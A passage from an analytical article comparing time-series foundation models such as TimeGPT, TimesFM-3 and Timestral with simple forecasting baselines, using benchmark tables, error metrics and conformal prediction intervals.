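The model's quantile forecasts were very wide. Its 10% and 90% quantiles were 21 and 131 arrivals on the first day, and 0 and 179 on the seventh. The range between them should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained all seven. If the days were independent, a well-calibrated model would do this about one time in five (0.8⁷ = 0.21), so it is not evidence of poor calibration.

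Graser's test of TimeGPT used more data. Her hourly bicycle counts from Vienna covered May to mid-August 2019, or roughly 100 daily cycles. The table gives the RMSE in bicycles.

| Method | 1 hour ahead | 12 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 7.02 | 7.02 | 7.04 |
| Seasonal naive (previous day) | 7.87 | 7.73 | 7.87 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.26 | 5.15 | 6.39 |
| TimeGPT | 2.32 | 4.84 | 5.67 |

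At 24 hours, TimeGPT's error was 28% below that of seasonal naive, so a foundation model can beat "repeat yesterday" with about one summer of hourly history. If Labbe used hourly data, it is harder to explain why his 209M model lost.

But the previous day's curve was a weak baseline in Vienna, where even the historical mean beat it. The errors in the table imply a 24-hour correlation of about 0.38, below the 0.5 needed for a repeated value to beat the mean. Graser suspects that operators restocked the stations at irregular times.

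She did not test the last-value rule, which repeats the latest count and could have been much stronger at short range. Its error can be estimated from that of automatic ARIMA. If the hourly counts follow an AR(1) process, an RMSE of 2.26 for the best forecast corresponds to about 2.29 for the last-value rule. TimeGPT's RMSE was 2.32, so it may have done no better than the last-value rule one hour ahead.

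### The last value on 2,217 series

Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, tested the last-value rule on a much larger scale. The last value is a single number, so he added an interval based on the sizes of past changes. He ranked the n past one-step changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and took the one at rank

k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

With 799 past changes, k is 760, so the 95% interval runs from the last value minus the 760th smallest change to the last value plus that change. This is an example of conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

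He scored the intervals with the Winkler score, which is lower for better intervals:

W = width of the interval + (2 / 0.05) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Otherwise, each unit of distance worsens the score as much as 40 units of width, so a forecaster can't get a good score merely by making the intervals narrow.

The 2,217 series included road traffic, electricity use and weather, recorded at intervals from a minute to a day. Each series had 800 values of initial history and 300 test values. The methods forecast one step at a time and received the true value after each step. The table shows how often the last-value interval beat some of the 19 other methods.

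| Other method | Share of series on which the last-value interval scored better |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive with an interval | 92% |
| Conformal Seasonal Pools (CSP), a method by Manokhin himself | 71% |
| Quantile regression | 48% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 33% |
| Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) | 24% |

Every trained method beat the last-value interval on more than half of the series, but some only barely passed half, such as quantile regression at 52%. The methods that beat it most clearly either adapt their intervals as conditions change or combine several models. On the median series, the last-value interval's score was 29% higher (worse) than SPCI's. The last-value intervals contained 91% of outcomes, below the intended 95%, but no other method's intervals contained more.

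None of the 19 methods was a pre-trained foundation model, so the study can't show how Timestral would do. It does show that a model's accuracy one step ahead means little unless it beats repeating the last value. One step was often very short, such as ten minutes on the 21 weather series, whereas a forecast of daily temperatures has to cover a day or more. Even at ten minutes, SPCI beat the last-value interval on every one of those weather series.

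### Why easy data can hide the value of simple methods

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that researchers too often test complex models on data with strong, regular cycles. These cycles are easy to forecast, so a method that needs little computation may do nearly as well as a complex one. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to use less predictable test data, including series with sudden breaks and changing volatility, and to compare every new deep-learning model with suitable simple and classical methods.

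Their main example is autoregression, which forecasts a weighted sum of recent values. It is an old method that takes little compute, but it isn't a naive baseline because it has to estimate the weights from past data. On an hourly dataset from an electrical transformer, its mean squared error was 0.358 at 96 steps ahead and 0.424 at 720. The original 2024 version of TimesFM, forecasting zero-shot, had errors of 0.421 and 0.514. Autoregression's errors were therefore 15% and 18% lower, or 8% and 9% lower in RMSE.

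This comparison doesn't extend easily to Timestral. The TimesFM model was two years old, and autoregression had the advantage of being fitted to the dataset's own training data. Saqur and colleagues also copied many of the other results from earlier papers, and such results can differ greatly depending on who ran the model. For DLinear, a simple linear model, they list errors of 0.605, 0.743 and 0.839 on the same dataset at 720 steps. Small differences between methods in their comparison are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

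Their paper also suggests why a model can lead on average but lose on particular series. It compares foundation models with the James–Stein estimator, which estimates many quantities at once and pulls each estimate towards a common value.

Suppose a statistician measures ten unknown levels once each, with an error variance of 1, and multiplies every measurement by 0.8 to pull it towards zero. (The actual estimator calculates the multiplier from the data.) For a true level θ, the expected squared error is

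0.8² + (0.2θ)²

Without the multiplier, the error for each level would be 1. If nine of the levels are 1 and the tenth is 5, the multiplier lowers the error to 0.68 for each of the nine and raises it to 1.64 for the tenth. The average error falls by 22%, but the estimate of the unusual level gets much worse.

A foundation model learns from many series in a similar way. The typical patterns in its training data improve its forecasts of typical series but can worsen its forecasts of an unusual one, especially when the history is too short to show how that series differs. This is only an analogy, but it is consistent with a model ranking first on a benchmark and losing to a simple baseline on one summer of Paris weather.

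### Evidence in favour of pre-trained models

Pre-trained models also do well on data chosen to be new to them. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) assembled 73 datasets that, according to the paper, no open-source foundation model released by then had trained on. It compared 53 forecasting methods, testing each from several starting points and tuning the settings of those that needed it. The table gives some results for tasks with a single series to forecast. A method's win rate is the average share of comparisons with other methods in which it had the lower MAE.

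| Method | Rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1 | 75.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 73.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 5 | 66.8% |
| ARIMA | 36 | 43.2% |
| Exponential smoothing | 37 | 42.1% |
| Seasonal naive | 49 | 29.4% |
| Sundial | 53 | 3.1% |

The 21 highest-ranked methods were all pre-trained. This is strong evidence that their advantage over seasonal naive doesn't come only from data leakage. But seasonal naive won 29% of its comparisons, and three pre-trained models (Lag-Llama, PatchTST-Granite and Sundial) ranked below it.

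The lower end of the ranking is less reliable. Sundial lost almost every comparison here, but in the GIFT-Eval scores that *Timestral* lists, its error is 25% below seasonal naive's. Two versions of another model, Time-MoE, have identical win rates on every measure, although one has four times as many parameters. These results suggest that some models didn't run correctly. That would also raise seasonal naive's win rate, because seasonal naive would easily beat a model that wasn't working.

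Goktas and colleagues didn't include the last-value rule, so their results don't show how often it would have won. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the differences. *TempusBench* appeared in April 2026, before TimesFM-3 and Timestral.

New datasets don't rule out every form of leakage either. Hyndman (2026) points out in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a series outside the training data can still be correlated with series inside it. The Covid pandemic, for example, affected many economic series at once, so a model trained on some of them would have an advantage in forecasting others from the same period.

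Hyndman therefore recommends that organisations test models on their own data by forecasting from a series of past dates and comparing the results with those of well-tuned statistical methods. Labbe's use of recent data follows part of this advice. A well-tuned method such as ARIMA with terms for the yearly cycle would be harder to beat than the one-line rules.

### Two gains of about a third

Labbe's test may still be the only published test of Timestral from outside Mistral. Mistral itself submitted the Timestral scores on the GIFT-Eval and TIME leaderboards, so they don't count as outside tests.

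In Labbe's test, the 209M model beat the baselines by a third when given three years of history, which is in line with Mistral's own results. *Timestral* reports that the model's average error is 34% lower than that of seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval, 37% lower on TIME, 39% lower on fev-bench and 35% lower on IND-Eval. Even the 5M model in the report is 30% better than seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval and 35% better on TIME and fev-bench.

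The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two sets of figures may measure different things. Mistral reports averages relative to seasonal naive, while Labbe reports a margin over every baseline in his test. As these three cases show, the choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the gain.

| Forecasts | Gain over the seasonal rule | Gain over the best simple rule tested |
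|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 on website arrivals | 45% | −1% |
| TimeGPT on bicycles, 24 hours ahead | 28% | 20% |
| TimesFM-3 on one group of GIFT-Eval series | 40% | 26% |

The last row comes from *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, where the best simple rule for that group was to extend a straight line. If GIFT-Eval compared each model with the best of several simple rules on every task, Timestral's average gain would also be smaller than 34%. A gain of a third over a good set of baselines would then be better than Timestral's usual performance.

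A model with an average gain of 34% can still do worse than the baseline on single tasks. For a rough idea of how often, suppose the logarithm of the error ratio between Timestral and seasonal naive follows a normal distribution across tasks, with a mean of ln 0.658, or −0.42. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of the ratios would lie between 0.49 and 0.89, and Timestral would do worse than seasonal naive on 8% of tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would do worse on 20%. Both standard deviations are only illustrations.

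### When simple rules win

The last-value rule is strongest at very short horizons. Manokhin also tested eight methods on six datasets with horizons of 24 hours or 30 days, and the last-value interval ranked worst. On the four hourly datasets, seasonal naive did better than it after two or three steps. By then the last value was out of date, and its interval was too narrow because it was based on one-step changes. The share of outcomes inside that interval fell from 99% at the first step to 64% partway through the day.

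He therefore proposed a way to choose between the two rules from the history alone. For a horizon of h steps and a cycle of m steps, a tester calculates

- the median of |y(t + h) − y(t)| over the past data, which is the typical error of repeating the last value
- the median of |y(t) − y(t − m)|, which is the typical error of seasonal naive

and uses the rule with the smaller median. This would suit a test like Labbe's, because it picks a strong baseline without using the test days. With several years of data, a tester could apply it to the yearly cycle, whereas one summer is too short to calculate the second median for a cycle of a year.

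It is hard for any model to forecast a series close to a random walk more accurately than the last-value rule does, even at long horizons. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on random walks, giving it 208 past values and having it forecast the next 48. Its error was 1.02 times that of the last-value rule. More history can't help much, because past steps of a random walk contain no information about future ones.

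Exchange rates are the standard real example. Saqur and colleagues recount that a series of papers on forecasting daily exchange rates up to two years ahead compared deep-learning models only with each other, although a naive forecast was more accurate than all of them. Manokhin's exchange-rate data give weaker evidence of the same kind. The last-value interval had a better average rank than DeepNPTS, a trained neural model, at 4.3 against 5.4 out of eight. On road traffic, which has a strong daily cycle, it had a worse average rank than DeepNPTS, at 7.2 against 5.7. CSP ranked best on both datasets, ahead of the last-value interval even on exchange rates.

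Simple rules can also beat forecasting models when a trend suddenly reverses. The Stochastic Parrot's daily arrivals once rose from 28 to 276 in eight days. TimesFM-3 forecast a further rise, but arrivals fell.

| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual arrivals | 204 | 199 | 120 | |
| TimesFM-3 | 304 | 329 | 359 | 156 |
| Last value, repeated | 276 | 276 | 276 | 102 |

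A straight-line forecast had an MAE of 123. The error for repeating the last value, 276, is calculated here from the reported arrivals. Repeating that value did better because it ignored the trend, and it would have been the worse choice if arrivals had kept rising as TimesFM-3 forecast. This is a single three-day episode, so it shows how a model can fail when a trend reverses, but not how often that happens.

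The evidence on short histories is mixed. The Stochastic Parrot's series had only 26 daily values, and TimesFM-3 tied with a forecast that repeated the previous day's value. But the test did not compare different amounts of history, so it is unclear whether a longer series would have changed the result. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, short histories favoured TimesFM-3 over classical methods that had to estimate a seasonal pattern.

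The last-value rule has no such pattern to estimate, so a short history doesn't weaken it in the same way. A foundation model can still beat a simple baseline if the history covers the relevant cycles. With Graser's three months of hourly data, TimeGPT easily beat the previous day's curve. One summer of daily temperatures, however, doesn't contain a full yearly cycle.
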